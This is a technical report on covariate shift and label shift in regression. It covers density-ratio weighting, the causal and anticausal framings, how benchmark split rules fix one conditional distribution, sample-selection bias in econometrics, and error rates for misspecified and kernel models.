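# Covariate shift and label shift in regression: what they are and which of them benchmarks vary

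## What covariate shift and label shift mean in regression

Covariate shift and label shift are two ways the data used to train a statistical model can differ from the data it is later applied to. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the distribution of outputs for a given input stays the same. Under label shift, the distribution of outputs changes, but the distribution of inputs for a given output stays the same. Both are types of dataset shift, also called distribution shift, which covers any difference between the two sets of data. Most research on covariate shift and label shift concerns classification, where the output is a category such as "spam" or "not spam". In regression the output is a number, such as a price or a temperature, which changes some of the mathematics.

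### Regression and the assumption of one distribution

A regression model predicts a number Y, the target, from inputs X, which statisticians also call covariates. The training distribution is the joint distribution of (X, Y) that supplies the examples for fitting. The test distribution is the joint distribution on which the model's errors count. The usual measure of error is the squared error, (Y − f(X))², where f(X) is the prediction. Its average over any distribution splits into two parts:

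E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(E[Y|X] − f(X))²]

The term E[Var(Y|X)] is the scatter of Y around its mean at a given X, and no choice of f can reduce it. The other term is zero when f(x) equals E[Y|X = x], the mean of Y given X = x. This function is called the regression function, and a model fitted by squared error approximates it.

Nobody knows the true distribution, so in practice people minimise the average squared error over the training examples. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, show that for any fixed predictor this average is an unbiased estimate of the expected error, provided that the examples are independent draws from the test distribution. If the training and test distributions differ, the average estimates the error on the wrong population. The regression function may also differ between them. Liu and Guo (2026), in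 *Learning under Target Shift*, therefore state the goal as the mean of Y given X under the test distribution, which may differ from the mean of Y given X under the training distribution.

### The definitions

Let p stand for training densities and q for test densities. Any joint density factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Covariate shift and label shift each hold one of the two conditionals fixed and let the marginal beside it move.

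- **Covariate shift:** q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y|x) = p(y|x).
- **Label shift:** q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x|y) = p(x|y).

Suppose an estate agent fits a model of sale price on floor area with sales from a suburb of large houses, then applies it to a district of small flats. This is covariate shift if homes of the same size sell for the same range of prices in both places. An example of label shift is a thermometer that an engineer calibrates in summer and uses in winter, where X is the reading and Y is the true temperature. The thermometer errs in the same way at each true temperature in both seasons, so P(X|Y) has not changed, but P(Y) has.

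Conditional shift is a change in P(Y|X) that has some cause other than label shift. Mortgage rates rise, and the same flat now sells for less. Many authors call this concept shift. The definition needs its exception because label shift usually moves P(Y|X) too, as Bayes' rule shows:

q(y|x) = p(x|y) q(y) / q(x)

In summer, a thermometer reading of 10 degrees is probably too low, so the best guess at the true temperature is above 10. In winter, 10 degrees may be warm for the season, and the best guess is below 10. The thermometer is the same in both seasons, but the regression function, which predicts the true temperature from the reading, has changed. Therefore, except in special cases, one pair of distributions cannot show both covariate shift and label shift in the strict sense.

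### Importance weighting

One identity connects the two distributions whatever the shift. For a loss ℓ(x, y), such as the squared error of a fixed predictor, multiply and divide by the training density inside the integral:

E_test[ℓ] = ∫ ℓ(x, y) q(x, y) dx dy = ∫ ℓ(x, y) [q(x, y) / p(x, y)] p(x, y) dx dy = E_train[w ℓ]

Here w(x, y) = q(x, y) / p(x, y) is the density ratio. Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by this ratio, so that the average weighted loss over training data estimates the error on test data. This requires overlap, meaning that p must be positive wherever q is, because otherwise the ratio's denominator is zero.

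The two shifts matter to this formula because each of them removes one variable from the ratio. Under covariate shift the conditional p(y|x) appears above and below the line and cancels:

w(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x) / [p(x) p(y|x)] = q(x) / p(x)

Under label shift p(x|y) cancels in the same way:

w(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y) / [p(y) p(x|y)] = q(y) / p(y)

If small flats make up 5 per cent of the agent's training sales and 40 per cent of sales in the new district, each small flat in the training data gets a weight of about eight, whatever its price. For the thermometer, the weight depends only on the true temperature. Under conditional shift, the terms generally don't cancel this way, so the weight depends on both x and y. Estimating it without further assumptions requires test examples with their targets.

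The two reduced ratios also require different data. Inputs are enough to estimate q(x) / p(x), and test inputs are often plentiful before any test targets have been measured. Estimating q(y) / p(y) directly requires test targets, so without them, methods for label shift have to infer the ratio from the inputs.

### When the target is a continuous number

In classification, the label-shift weight for each class is its share of the real data divided by its share of the training data, so with K classes there are K values to find. Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, describes a spam filter trained on mail that is half spam and used on real mail that is one-tenth spam. The weights are 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for spam and 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for everything else. No weight can exceed one divided by the training share of its class, which is 2 for both classes here.

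In regression, the weight is a function defined at every possible target value, including values that no training example takes. Liu and Guo describe this as a change from a finite-dimensional vector to an infinite-dimensional function. Estimating that function typically means solving an ill-posed integral equation, in which small errors in the data can produce large errors in the solution.

The function can also grow without limit. Let the training targets follow a standard normal distribution, and let the test targets follow the same bell curve moved up by one standard deviation. The ratio of the two densities is then

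w(y) = exp(y − ½)

which is about 0.6 at the training mean, 4.5 at two standard deviations above it and 12 at three. A handful of training examples in the upper tail carries much of the weighted average. And because numbers have an order, a test set can contain targets above the largest one in training, where p(y) is zero and no weight exists. The nearest thing in classification would be a class that the training data lack altogether, which most people would treat as a different problem. In regression it is an ordinary request: find a stronger material, or forecast a hotter day than any on record.

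### Where the terms came from

The term covariate shift dates from 2000, when Hidetoshi Shimodaira published *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Shimodaira had in mind sample surveys and designed experiments, where the covariates in the sample follow a different distribution from those in the population. The paper's main result is that when a model is misspecified, meaning its family of curves does not contain the true one, the best weight for each observation's log-likelihood, as the sample grows, is the ratio of the population's covariate density to the sample's.

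Label shift has a separate origin in classification. Saerens and colleagues (2002) studied how to use maximum likelihood to estimate the class proportions in a new, unlabelled dataset. Amos Storkey defined both kinds of shift in a chapter of the 2009 book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, using a different factorisation for each. In Storkey's account, covariate shift occurs when P(Y|X)P(X) is the model that generates the data and P(X) changes. Prior probability shift, an older name for label shift, occurs when a causal model P(X|Y)P(Y) holds and P(Y) changes.

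The word "causal" became the centre of the subject in 2012. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, considered the simplest case, a cause, an effect and no hidden common cause. They assumed that the mechanism, meaning the distribution of the effect given the cause, carries no information about the distribution of the cause. If one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change with it. What this implies for prediction depends on which of the two variables is the input:

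- **Causal prediction**, where X causes Y. The mechanism is P(Y|X), so new inputs should leave it alone, and covariate shift is the natural expectation. Their example is the prediction of splicing patterns from genomic sequences. Sequences differ between species, while the splicing machinery may be stable across evolution.
- **Anticausal prediction**, where Y causes X. The mechanism is P(X|Y), and label shift is the natural expectation. A person intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the image from which a program must recover it.

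They illustrated the anticausal case with a regression, X = Y + noise, with Y and the noise independent and uniform. The mean of X given Y is a straight line, but the mean of Y given X is not, and its shape depends on P(Y). For example, if Y lies between 0 and 1 and the noise between −0.25 and 0.25, the best prediction of Y is X itself for X between 0.25 and 0.75. Outside that range, the limits on Y rule out some values, and the slope drops from 1 to ½, so the best prediction at X = 1 is 0.875. If the test targets are instead uniform between 0 and 2 and the noise is unchanged, the upper bend moves from X = 0.75 to X = 1.75, and the best prediction at X = 1 becomes 1.

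Schölkopf and colleagues proved no theorems and gathered only indirect evidence. Their assumption also implies that extra inputs without targets should help a learner in anticausal problems but not in causal ones. They checked that prediction against results from three earlier studies, which agreed with it. A decade later, *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) firmly restated the point about shift, that the conditional should be invariant only in the causal direction.

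This is a persuasive guide to what to expect from nature when there are only two variables, but real regressions are more complicated. A model of blood sugar might use both diet, a cause, and thirst, an effect, as inputs, in which case neither factorisation isolates a single mechanism. The way people collect data can also determine which distributions change, regardless of the causal direction. Storkey had already described samples whose selection depends on a common effect of both variables, which changes both the distribution of the cause and the apparent mechanism.

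Zhang and colleagues developed methods based on the anticausal reading in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), one of the few early works to handle a continuous Y. They called label shift "target shift", and papers on regression often use their name for it. They used "conditional shift" for a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) fixed, whereas here the term means a change in P(Y|X). They called a change in both P(Y) and P(X|Y) "generalized target shift".

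### How authors use the words

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collected the definitions then in print, which already conflicted. Most of the explicit definitions of covariate shift kept P(Y|X) fixed, but one required it to change. The paper proposed using "covariate shift" only for problems in which X causes Y, and "prior probability shift" only for those in which Y causes X. These definitions are stricter than the ones above, which refer only to distributions and not to causal direction.

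"Label shift" is often used loosely to mean any change in P(Y). Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, a benchmark of 15 classification tasks, define covariate, label and concept shift as changes in p(x), p(y) and p(y|x), and add that nearly every real case mixes all three. In a footnote, they call this "a slight abuse of the terminology". The usage is convenient because anyone with labelled data can check whether P(Y) changed. But it drops the requirement that P(X|Y) stay fixed, which justifies weighting by q(y) / p(y). A benchmark can therefore show a large "label shift" in this sense even when there is no reason to expect a label-shift correction to work on it.

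*BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predicting the properties of molecules, groups label shift with concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. It holds out the molecules with the rarest property values and describes the result as "concept or label shift", adding that a covariate shift may come with it. But for most of its datasets, the same kind of quantum-chemical calculation supplies the property values on both sides of the split, so the relation between molecule and property stays the same and only the selection of molecules changes. Raschka defines label shift as a change in p(y) with p(y|x) unchanged, but an unchanged p(y|x) is the condition for covariate shift. This appears to be a mistake for p(x|y), because the same sentence calls the fixed quantity the "class-conditional distribution".

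The error has more serious consequences in *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (Pathak, Sen and colleagues, 2023). They trained transformers to infer a linear rule from a series of example pairs and apply it to a new input. To test "label shift", they multiplied the rule's coefficients by factors from 0.33 to 3, or added a small constant vector to them, and left the input distribution unchanged. This changes P(Y), but it also changes both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y). Without noise, for example, doubling the coefficients means that a given output comes from inputs half as large in the direction of the coefficient vector. Strictly, this is conditional shift, so their finding that the transformer was fairly sensitive to rescaled coefficients is not evidence about label shift.

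Covariate shift attracts a different mistake. Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022), in *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, give the standard definition and then gloss it as a change in the input distribution while the output distribution stays put. In general that is false. The test distribution of Y is an average of the fixed conditional over the new inputs,

q(y) = ∫ p(y|x) q(x) dx

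and if small flats replace large houses, the typical price falls. The gloss does fit their own data. They simulated the stretching of a soft block with a stiff, digit-shaped inclusion and predicted the strain energy from a map of the stiffness. They trained on inclusions 100 and 90 times as stiff as the background and tested on 75 and 50. An inclusion that stiff hardly deforms, so the energy barely depends on the exact figure.

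When Yuan and colleagues lowered the stiffness to 25 and 10, the energies changed, and they classed this as a separate problem, "mechanism shift". But the stiffness is part of the input map, and the same physical simulation computes the energy throughout, so this is also covariate shift by their definition. Here the target's marginal distribution changes along with the inputs.

From here on, covariate shift means that P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not, and label shift means that P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. Where the evidence shows only that the distribution of the targets changed, this report uses the phrase "a change in P(Y)", whatever term the study used.

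## Why the two shifts exclude each other and how a split rule picks one

### Three test sets with the same targets

Let N(m, v) be the normal distribution with mean m and variance v. In training, X follows N(0, 1) and Y = X + noise, where the noise is independent of X and also follows N(0, 1). Y then follows N(0, 2). The best predictor is f(x) = x, and its mean squared error is 1, the variance of the noise.

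Now suppose the targets in a test set follow N(2, 2), with the same spread as before but a mean 2 units higher. At least three different changes could have produced this result.

- **Covariate shift.** X moves to N(2, 1), and Y is still X plus the same noise. The best predictor is still f, with an error of 1.
- **Label shift.** P(X|Y) stays as it was in training. Half of the variance of Y came from X and half from the noise, so X given Y = y follows N(y/2, ½). Raising the mean of Y by 2 therefore raises the mean of X by only 1, and X follows N(1, 1). The best predictor becomes x + 1. The old one is 1 too low everywhere, and its error rises to 1 + 1² = 2.
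- **Conditional shift.** X stays at N(0, 1), but the relation becomes Y = X + 2 + noise. The old predictor is 2 too low everywhere, and its error rises to 1 + 2² = 5.

A histogram of the test targets looks the same in all three cases, so nobody can identify the shift from it. A wrong guess is costly. Someone who assumes label shift and weights the training data accordingly will learn x + 1, which helps in two of the cases and does harm in the other:

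| Test set | Test inputs | Best predictor | Error of x | Error of x + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | N(2, 1) | x | 1 | 2 |
| Label shift | N(1, 1) | x + 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Conditional shift | N(0, 1) | x + 2 | 5 | 2 |

Test inputs without targets can't show which shift has occurred either. Inputs that follow N(1, 1) fit the label shift above, which moves the mean of Y by 2, but they fit equally well a covariate shift that moves it by 1. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) notes that in classification, it is impossible to know in advance which of the two shifts has occurred without test labels, and that models built on the two assumptions tend to give conspicuously different estimates. The conditional shift can't be detected from the inputs at all, because the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs even though the error rises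 fivefold. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) points out that anyone who watches only the inputs in such a case would have to estimate that performance has not changed.

Even both histograms together don't determine how Y depends on X. Inputs from N(1, 1) and targets from N(2, 2) would also fit Y = 3 − X + noise, where the slope has reversed. Telling these relationships apart requires test examples that pair each input with its target.

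### Why both conditionals cannot stay fixed

Suppose that a shift leaves both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) as they were. The joint density ratio then reduces to q(x) / p(x) and also to q(y) / p(y), by the same cancellations that simplify importance weights. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, sets out this link between each shift and a ratio in one variable for targets of any kind, including real numbers. Since both expressions equal the same joint ratio,

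q(x) / p(x) = q(y) / p(y)

for every pair (x, y) that has positive density in training.

The left side depends only on x and the right side only on y. In the example, normal noise is unbounded, so every x can occur with every y. If y is held fixed while x varies, the right side does not change, so the left side must equal the same number c for every x, which means q(x) = c p(x). Both densities integrate to 1, so c = 1. The same argument gives q(y) = p(y), so there is no shift.

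If the noise is bounded, some pairs of input and target are impossible, and the argument needs several steps. Two input values must have the same ratio if some target value can occur with both. A flat of 50 square metres can sell for the same price as one of 60, and one of 60 for the same price as one of 70, so all three sizes have the same ratio. If such chains link all the inputs, they all have the same ratio, which must be 1. For continuous variables, this holds if the region of possible pairs, called the support, is connected, meaning all in one piece.

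The normal example also shows the conflict, because its three test sets are the same cloud of points moved to different places. If the cloud moves by a in the X direction and by b in the Y direction, the best predictor becomes x + (b − a), so covariate shift requires b = a. The mean of X given Y = y becomes y/2 + (a − b/2), so label shift requires b = 2a. Both conditions hold only if a and b are zero.

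### When one shift can be both

The chain breaks if the possible pairs fall into separate groups. Suppose every flat in the estate agent's data is smaller and cheaper than every house, and the share of flats rises from 5 to 40 per cent with no change within either group. The density ratio is 8 for every flat and about 0.63 for every house, whether calculated from sizes or from prices. Both marginals change and both conditionals stay fixed, so this is both a covariate shift and a label shift.

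If the target has no noise, so that Y = g(X) exactly, every label shift is also a covariate shift. Each input then occurs with only one target value, so no chain of shared inputs connects different target values. Changing how often each target value occurs can't change P(Y|X), because an input x still gives g(x). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes this exception, which holds even when Y causes X. It adds that label-shift methods are often the better choice in such cases, because labels tend to have far fewer dimensions than inputs.

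Conversely, a covariate shift is also a label shift only if all inputs that share a target value have the same density ratio. This always holds if g never gives two inputs the same target. But if Y = X² and X follows N(0, 1) in training, a target of 4 comes equally often from X = 2 and X = −2. If the distribution of X changes to N(2, 1), the value 2 becomes about 3,000 times as likely as −2, so P(X|Y) changes and the shift is only a covariate shift. If it instead changes to N(0, 4), the two values remain equally likely, and the shift is both a covariate shift and a label shift.

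According to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), existing theories of distribution shift assume a noise-free labelling function, which leaves out label noise and hidden confounders. Datasets whose targets come from a deterministic calculation, such as the simulated energies of Yuan and colleagues, meet this assumption if the inputs include everything the calculation uses.

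Nearly noise-free targets come close to the exception. If the noise in the example has variance 0.01 instead of 1, a label shift that raises the mean of Y by 2 raises the mean of X by 1.98. The best predictor becomes roughly x + 0.02, and the old predictor's error rises from 0.0100 to 0.0104. The two shifts exclude each other however small the noise is, but the exclusion matters more in practice as the noise grows.

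### What a split rule preserves

Researchers can create a shift by dividing one dataset, and then the split rule determines which conditional stays fixed. Let p₀(x, y) be the density of the whole pool of examples, t(x, y) the probability that the rule puts an example in the test set, and T the share of the pool that ends up there. The test and training densities are

q(x, y) = p₀(x, y) t(x, y) / T

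p(x, y) = p₀(x, y) [1 − t(x, y)] / (1 − T)

Suppose that t depends only on x. At a given x, the rule multiplies the density of every possible y by the same number, and that number cancels:

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) t(x) / ∫ p₀(y′|x) t(x) dy′ = p₀(y|x)

The training side works the same way, with 1 − t(x) in place of t(x). Both sides have the same P(Y|X) as the pool, so the result is covariate shift. By the same argument with x and y exchanged, a rule that depends only on y preserves P(X|Y) and produces label shift. In both cases the density ratio is the odds of being assigned to the test set, t / (1 − t), times the constant (1 − T) / T.

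The derivation does not depend on which variable causes the other. Temperature causes a thermometer's reading, but pooling a year of readings and splitting them by the reading still produces covariate shift.

All three test sets in the example can come from split rules. Mix equal numbers of training and test examples into a pool, then look for the rule that separates them again. The odds that it must give each example of landing in the test set are:

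- exp(2x − 2) for the covariate shift
- exp(y − 1) for the label shift
- exp(2(y − x) − 2) for the conditional shift

The rule for the conditional shift uses y − x, the amount by which the target exceeds the old prediction. So if an estate agent builds the test set from homes that sold for more than the model predicted, the split will produce a conditional shift even if the market never changed.

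These odds change smoothly, so both sides keep some examples of every kind. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) use such a rule in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, with a logistic probability based on one physical variable. If a cut-off instead puts every home above 100 square metres in the test set, no size appears on both sides. P(Y|X) is then the same only in the sense that both sides came from one pool, and nobody could check this by comparing them. Importance weighting is also impossible without overlap.

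### Rules that use something the model does not see

The selection result requires that X contain whatever the rule uses. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) illustrate this in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* with a simulated regression. Y is the volume of a tumour, M is the dose of a contrast agent, and X is a feature of the resulting scan, computed as X = Y + M + noise. P(Y|X) stays the same if researchers discard scans based on the image itself, for example because the signal is weak, but it changes if patients with a low dose are less likely to enter the training data.

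Selecting patients by dose changes P(Y|X), even though dose is unrelated to tumour size, because a bright scan can come from a large tumour or a large dose. When low doses are rare in training, a given brightness indicates a smaller tumour than it would in the full population, so the model will underestimate tumours in patients who received little of the agent. P(X|Y) changes too, so this is neither covariate shift nor label shift. Adding the dose, M, to the inputs would turn the same selection into covariate shift.

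In a similar example from *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (Federici, Tomioka and Forré, 2021), a model predicts cholesterol from blood pressure, and the training data over-represent people who complained of chest pain. The fitted line overestimates cholesterol at every blood pressure.

Discarding detail from the inputs has the same effect as leaving out a variable. If the model in the covariate shift example receives only an indicator of whether X is above 1, the mean of Y for inputs above 1 is about 1.5 in training and 2.3 in the test set, because the test inputs above 1 lie further above it. The relation between Y and the model's cruder input has changed, even though the relation between Y and the full X has not. In *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, Tasche (2022) demonstrates this for classification and proves that covariate shift is guaranteed to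 hold after the reduction only if the reduced inputs keep all the information that the full inputs carried about the label. Label shift still holds when detail is discarded, because if P(X|Y) is fixed, the distribution of anything computed from X, given Y, is fixed too.

Some splits are made by date, hospital or laboratory. For these, the selection result guarantees that P(Y|X) is the same on both sides only if the model receives the splitting variable as an input, or if that variable adds no information about Y beyond what the inputs provide.

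### The other marginal usually moves too

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* says the two standard assumptions "disallow simultaneous changes of both features and labels". This is misleading if it refers to the marginal distributions. In the covariate-shift test set, the means of X and Y both rise by 2. In the label-shift test set, the mean of X rises by 1 and the mean of Y by 2. Each assumption keeps one conditional distribution fixed, so a change in one marginal usually changes the other.

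Liu and Guo derive the exact relation for label shift:

q(x) / p(x) = E_train[ q(Y) / p(Y) | X = x ]

The input ratio at x is the average of the target ratio over the targets that occur with x in training. In the example, the target ratio is exp(y − 1). Its average at a given x is exp(x − ½), which matches the density ratio of N(1, 1) to N(0, 1). Under covariate shift, the same formula holds with X and Y exchanged.

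For the input marginal to stay the same, that average must be 1 at every x. This can happen if the inputs carry no information about the part of Y that changed. For example, a fuel gauge might show only whether a tank is more or less than half full. If tanks that used to be 60 per cent full are now 90 per cent full, P(Y) has changed but the readings have not. According to *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024), this cannot happen if the distributions of X for different values of Y are linearly independent, meaning that no linear combination of some of them equals another. Covariate shift can likewise leave P(Y) unchanged if it affects only inputs unrelated to the target, such as the colour of a home's front door.

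### Two meanings of "varying only one"

A benchmark that "varies only one shift" could either hold one conditional fixed or change one marginal while holding the other fixed. In the example, no test set does both, because fixing a conditional changes both marginals. Only the conditional-shift test set changes a single marginal, and it has the largest error of the three.

A researcher could easily mistake a conditional shift for label shift. Suppose someone wants to test the effect of higher prices alone, so they make homes of each size equally common in training and test by putting the more expensive half of each size in the test set. P(X) is then identical in both sets and P(Y) differs. This is a conditional shift because the rule depends on both size and price, and test prices are higher than training prices at every size.

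One can also measure how much each distribution moves. Federici and colleagues treat the split as a random variable s, and define the total shift as the mutual information between s and the pair (X, Y), which is the amount that an example reveals about which side it came from. It splits into two parts:

I(X, Y; s) = I(X; s) + I(Y; s | X)

They call the two parts covariate shift and concept shift. Label shift has no term of its own here, and a pure label shift shows up partly under each heading. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a related measure of the difference between two distributions, splits in the same way and has simple values for normal distributions. In the example, the divergence of the test distribution from the training distribution is as follows, where zero means that a distribution has not changed:

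| Test set | Total | X | Y given X | Y | X given Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Label shift | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional shift | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The total shift in the joint distribution equals the shift in X plus the shift in Y given X. It also equals the shift in Y plus the shift in X given Y, so the part attributed to a marginal depends on which variable is factored first. Among shifts that produce the same new target histogram, label shift has the smallest total because it leaves the distribution of X given Y unchanged.

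Two shifts in sequence can also look like a change in the relation between X and Y. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* shows that any shift whose density ratio is a function of x times a function of y amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. The conditional shift in the example is one of these. Starting from the training distribution, a label shift that raises the mean of Y by 4 also raises the mean of X to 2 and changes the best predictor to x + 2. A covariate shift that then moves X back to N(0, 1) gives Y = X + 2 + noise, exactly as if the relation itself had changed. Even with unlimited paired data, one could not tell which had happened without knowing how the data came about.

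Some conditional shifts cannot arise this way. If the slope doubles, so that Y = 2X + noise, the density ratio is exp(xy − 3x²/2). Because the exponent contains the product xy, the ratio does not factor into a function of x times a function of y, so no sequence of covariate and label shifts could have produced this shift.

### Sampling on regressors and sampling on the outcome

Economists drew the same distinction decades ago, when they asked which samples bias a regression. They call sampling exogenous if it depends only on the regressors (X) and endogenous if it depends on the outcome (Y). The sample corresponds to the training distribution and the population to the test distribution.

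*The Evaluation of Results from Truncated Samples* (Hausman and Wise, 1976) studied a New Jersey experiment with a negative income tax, which pays money to low-earning families. The organisers had excluded families whose income in the previous year was more than one and a half times the poverty line. Most well-educated people earn too much to qualify for such a sample, so those who remain tend to have unusually low earnings for their education. In a regression of earnings on education, the noise is therefore correlated with X (education), and the fitted line is too flat.

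In the example, training only on cases with Y below 0 lowers the least-squares slope from 1 to about 0.53, while training only on cases with X below 0 leaves it at 1. The cut on Y does preserve the slope of the reverse regression, of X on Y, at ½, but that is little help in predicting Y.

Hausman and Wise could not avoid the problem by using earnings from later years either, even though no income limit applied then. They estimated that permanent differences between people accounted for about 86 per cent of the variation in earnings that their regressors did not explain, so a man whose earnings were low for his education before the experiment usually had low earnings during it. Weights could not have restored families who were missing altogether. Hausman and Wise instead corrected for the cut-off with a model of the truncated distribution, which required them to assume that log earnings were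 normally distributed.

If a design merely samples some outcomes more heavily than others, weighting each example in inverse proportion to its chance of selection can correct the imbalance. For selection on X, *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) writes the weight as Pr(s = 1) / Pr(s = 1 | x), where s = 1 means that an example enters the sample. The same formula with y in place of x corrects endogenous sampling.

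Solon, Haider and Wooldridge (2015), in *What Are We Weighting For?*, list correcting for endogenous sampling as one of three motives for weighting in research on causal effects, and warn that each motive sometimes doesn't apply where practitioners assume it does. When sampling depends only on the regressors and the model has the right form, unweighted regression already converges to the true relation, and weights usually just make the estimates noisier. These conclusions don't carry over to a misspecified model. For descriptive statistics, Solon and colleagues recommend weights whenever the sample doesn't represent the population. A sample of mostly large houses can give the correct price for each size but the wrong average price, because selecting on size, X, also changes the distribution of prices, P(Y).

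Endogenous designs were popular because they directed money to the people of most interest. In *Technical Problems in Social Experimentation* (1985), Hausman and Wise describe several, including an income experiment in Gary, Indiana, that divided people into five groups by income, and an electricity-pricing trial in Connecticut that sampled heavy users more often because their response would have the largest effect on revenue. Hausman and Wise propose selecting on predicted income instead, calculated from education, age, training and union membership. This turns a split on Y into a split on X, but it loses much of the original design's precision, since such variables explained only about a quarter of the variation in log earnings. The regression must also include the variables used for the prediction, or selection will again depend on something missing from the model.

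## Theory of shifted inputs

Covariate shift doesn't change the regression function, because E[Y|X = x] depends only on P(Y|X). A model that already predicts this mean correctly at every x needs no correction when P(X) changes. Its average error can still rise if the test inputs fall where Y is noisier, but no other model would do better there. Real models miss the regression function by more in some places than in others, and a shift in the inputs changes how much each place counts. There are three ways this can do harm:

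- **Misspecification.** The model's family of curves does not contain the regression function, and the best compromise for the training inputs is a poor one for the test inputs.
- **Too little data.** The family does contain it, but few training examples lie where the test inputs fall, so the fit there is noisy.
- **No overlap.** No training examples lie there at all, and the prediction rests entirely on assumptions about the shape of the curve.

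### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose that Y = X² + noise, where the noise has variance 1, and that someone fits a straight line. In training, X follows N(0, 1). The parabola is symmetric around zero, so the best line is flat: y = 1, with a mean squared error of 3. In the test set, X follows N(2, 1). Writing X = 2 + Z, where Z follows N(0, 1), the flat line misses by

Y − 1 = 3 + 4Z + Z² + noise

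which has mean 4 and variance 16 + 2 + 1 = 19, so the test error is 4² + 19 = 35. The best line for the test inputs is y = 4x − 3. It misses by Z² − 1 + noise, and its error is 3. Of the flat line's 35, then, 1 is noise, 2 is the price of using any straight line, and 32 comes from using the wrong one.

Importance weighting recovers the right one. The inputs move as in the earlier covariate-shift example, so the density ratio is again exp(2x − 2), and with enough data the weighted fit approaches 4x − 3. But about half of the total weight falls on inputs above 2, which make up only 23 of every 1,000 training examples. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

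n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For a large sample, the effective sample size is roughly n divided by the mean of w². Here the test mean is shifted by two standard deviations and the mean of w² is e⁴, or about 55, so 1,000 examples give an effective sample size of about 18. For a shift of d standard deviations, the divisor is exp(d²), so the same 1,000 examples give an effective sample size of 368 when d = 1 and about 0.1 when d = 3.

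Even the figure of 18 is hard to estimate from a sample. Half of the mean of w² comes from inputs above 4, which occur about three times in 100,000 training draws. A sample of 1,000 usually contains none, so applying the formula to that sample's own weights usually gives a number that is too high.

One compromise is to raise the weights to a power γ between 0 and 1. This gives up some accuracy in the limit for a more stable fit:

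| γ | Line approached | Its test error | Effective examples per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | y = 1 | 35 | 1,000 |
| ½ | y = 2x | 8 | 368 |
| 1 (full weights) | y = 4x − 3 | 3 | 18 |

Kimura and Hino also describe relative weights, q / [(1 − γ)p + γq], which can never exceed 1/γ.

Weighting finds the best model in the chosen family, but that model may still be bad if the family does not contain the regression function. A better remedy here is to add an x² term, so that the family does contain it. An unweighted fit to 1,000 examples then has an expected test error of about 1.02, compared with 3 for the best possible line.

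### When the model is right

In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira derived density-ratio weights for misspecified models and showed that uniform weights are best for large samples if the model is correct. Tian (2024) explains this in *Lecture 3* by noting that the true parameters of a correct model give the highest expected log-likelihood at every x, so they also give the highest average over any distribution of inputs.

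Weighting a correct model increases its expected test error. For example, with a straight-line relation, Y = X + noise, and the same two input distributions as before, an unweighted line fitted to 1,000 examples has an expected test error about 0.006 above the minimum of 1. The weighted line approaches the same answer as the sample grows, but in large samples its excess error is about 55 times as large.

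The 0.006 is itself three times what the excess would be without a shift, and this is the harm from too little data. Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*, derived a general form of it. Suppose the training and test inputs vary along the same set of perpendicular directions, with mean squares sᵢ in training and tᵢ in the test set. If nothing limits the size of the coefficients, the smallest worst-case excess error of any estimator linear in the training targets is

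(σ²/n) Σ tᵢ/sᵢ

where σ² is the noise variance. One direction in which the test inputs vary widely and the training inputs hardly vary can dominate the sum. Lei and colleagues conclude that a correct linear model under covariate shift needs a different kind of regularisation, meaning a penalty or shrinkage that keeps coefficients small. Ordinary ridge regression shrinks most where the training inputs vary least, whereas their estimator shrinks most where the test inputs vary least, since mistakes there cost little. In one constructed case with d inputs, ridge regression is worse by a factor of at least the order of d^(1/4), however well one tunes it.

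### Rates for kernel regression

People who don't know the shape of the curve often use a flexible method. Much of the theory concerns kernel ridge regression, which starts from a kernel K(x, x′), a measure of how similar two inputs are. Its prediction at x is a weighted sum of the similarities between x and the training inputs. The kernel defines a space of functions H and a norm ‖f‖ that measures the complexity of a function, typically its roughness. The fit minimises

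(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

over H, where λ sets the penalty on complexity.

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, asked how well this works without weights. They assume that the regression function lies in H, that the kernel is bounded, that the noise has light tails, and that the density ratio never exceeds some number B. The kernel's eigenvalues describe how rich H is. If the jth eigenvalue shrinks like j^(−2a), then with a suitable λ the average squared distance from the regression function, over test inputs, is with high probability at most a constant times

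(σ² B log n / n)^(2a/(2a+1))

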